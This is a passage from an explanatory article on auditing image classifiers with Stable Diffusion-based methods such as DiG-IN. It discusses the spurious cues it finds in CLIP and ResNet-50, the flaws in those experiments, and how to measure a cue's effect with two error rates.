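$$\max_{z_T,\,C,\,\varnothing}\;\;p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image that Stable Diffusion generates from the starting noise $z_T$, the numerical code $C$ for the text, and the code $\varnothing$ for an empty text. A typical example of the class gets a high probability from both classifiers and so a difference near 0. The search therefore moves towards unusual images.

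Stable Diffusion begins with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. Because the sampler is deterministic, DiG-IN can send the gradient back through all 25 denoising steps to adjust the noise and both codes. It does this 15 times. It computes the loss on 16 randomly cropped and slightly noisy views of the image, which makes an adversarial pattern less likely to succeed.

The most informative comparison was between ConvNeXt and CLIP. CLIP had no training on ImageNet's labels and instead picks the class name whose vector best matches that of the image. DiG-IN generated four kinds of image that CLIP got wrong:

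- waffles, which it called "waffle iron";
- stone arch bridges, which it called "steel arch bridge";
- spoons on a wooden table, which it called "wooden spoon";
- the words "space bar" against a background of stars, which it called "space bar".

CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name regardless of how they fit together. Replacing ConvNeXt with a vision transformer produced much the same errors, which suggests that they come from CLIP.

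Augustin then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for real examples and found many misclassified stone bridges and spoons on wooden tables. ConvNeXt also misclassified some real waffles, and only a few images fitted the description of a bar in space. The paper gives no error rates for these searches. The search tool also uses CLIP to match images to text, so it returns the images that CLIP connects most strongly with words such as "arch bridge", which are the ones most likely to produce the error.

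ImageNet's own validation set provides a fairer figure. CLIP classified 7 of the set's 50 "viaduct" photographs (14%) as "steel arch bridge", so the error is real, but most viaducts don't cause it.

Generated images like these are good for finding failures that nobody thought to look for, but poor at isolating a cue, because the search can change the object, background and style all at once.

### Real photographs edited with DiG-IN

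DiG-IN can also edit an existing photograph. It inverts the photograph, replaces the class name in its caption, and then optimises the target probability while penalising changes to the background. Augustin edited misclassified bridges towards "viaduct". In the two examples shown, CLIP's probability for "steel arch bridge" fell from 0.99 to 0.01 and from 0.82 to 0.01. The edits mainly changed the shape of the arch, so Augustin concludes that CLIP separates the two classes by arch shape.

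Unlike the generated images, these edits can be compared with an original. But the new caption contains the word "viaduct", so Stable Diffusion may reshape the arches before the classifier has any influence. A better test would be to change only the arch in all 7 misclassified validation photographs, using a prompt that names neither class.

In another experiment, DiG-IN edits the background of a real photograph while protecting the object. Each edit raises or lowers the activation of one neuron in the last layer of a ResNet-50, chosen from those that earlier researchers had labelled as responding to something other than the class object. For "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand. For "prairie chicken", the same happened with dry grass. The classifier's confidence in the class rose when the sand or grass was added and fell when it was removed,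 though the animal hardly changed.

This looks like the second and third steps together, but the confidence is not independent evidence. A classifier computes its raw score for a class by multiplying each last-layer activation by a weight and adding up the results. If a neuron has a weight of 0.5 and its activation rises from 2 to 8, the score rises by 3 whatever the picture shows. The experiment shows what the neuron responds to. Confirming the effect would take a separate edit that removes the sand without using the neuron.

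The paper also infers that sand alone would trigger "fiddler crab". The edits don't test this, because the crab is still in the images. A further experiment tests a similar claim about white sharks. DiG-IN increased one of the components from *Spurious Features Everywhere* in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The water surface changed and the prediction became "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

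### Existing models in later audits

The 2025 audits described earlier concentrate on the second step. RoentMod's two medical readers checked far more edits than any of the ImageNet studies, but found that many changed more than the requested finding. SAIA's final check used separately generated images, so it did not carry out the third step. DiffEx uses the training photographs to explain the dog collar, but that explanation is a guess.

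GIFT includes both the second and third steps, because it adds each named concept to some images and removes it from others. Its findings therefore come from a more complete procedure than the findings about flowers.

### Enough to flip a prediction

A single edit may not reveal every feature that affects a classifier's prediction. For the white shark class, DVCE's edits added cage bars, while DiG-IN's changed the water. Either change can be enough to alter the prediction in some photographs, but an auditor who had seen only the bars would have had no reason to check whether the water mattered.

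An edit can flip a classifier's prediction even if the feature it changes usually makes no difference. Suppose a classifier gives 4 points for a visible bee and 3 for flowers, and predicts "bee" when the total is above 2. Adding flowers to an empty lawn flips the prediction to "bee". Removing them from a clear photograph of a bee does not change the prediction, because the bee alone still scores 4. The flowers affect the prediction only when the bee is missing, hidden or too small to recognise.

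An auditor can distinguish these cases by reporting two rates. The first is the share of flower photographs without a bee that the classifier calls "bee", which measures how often the cue causes a false alarm. The second is the share of correctly classified bee photographs that it misclassifies once the flowers are removed, which measures how often a correct answer depended on the flowers.
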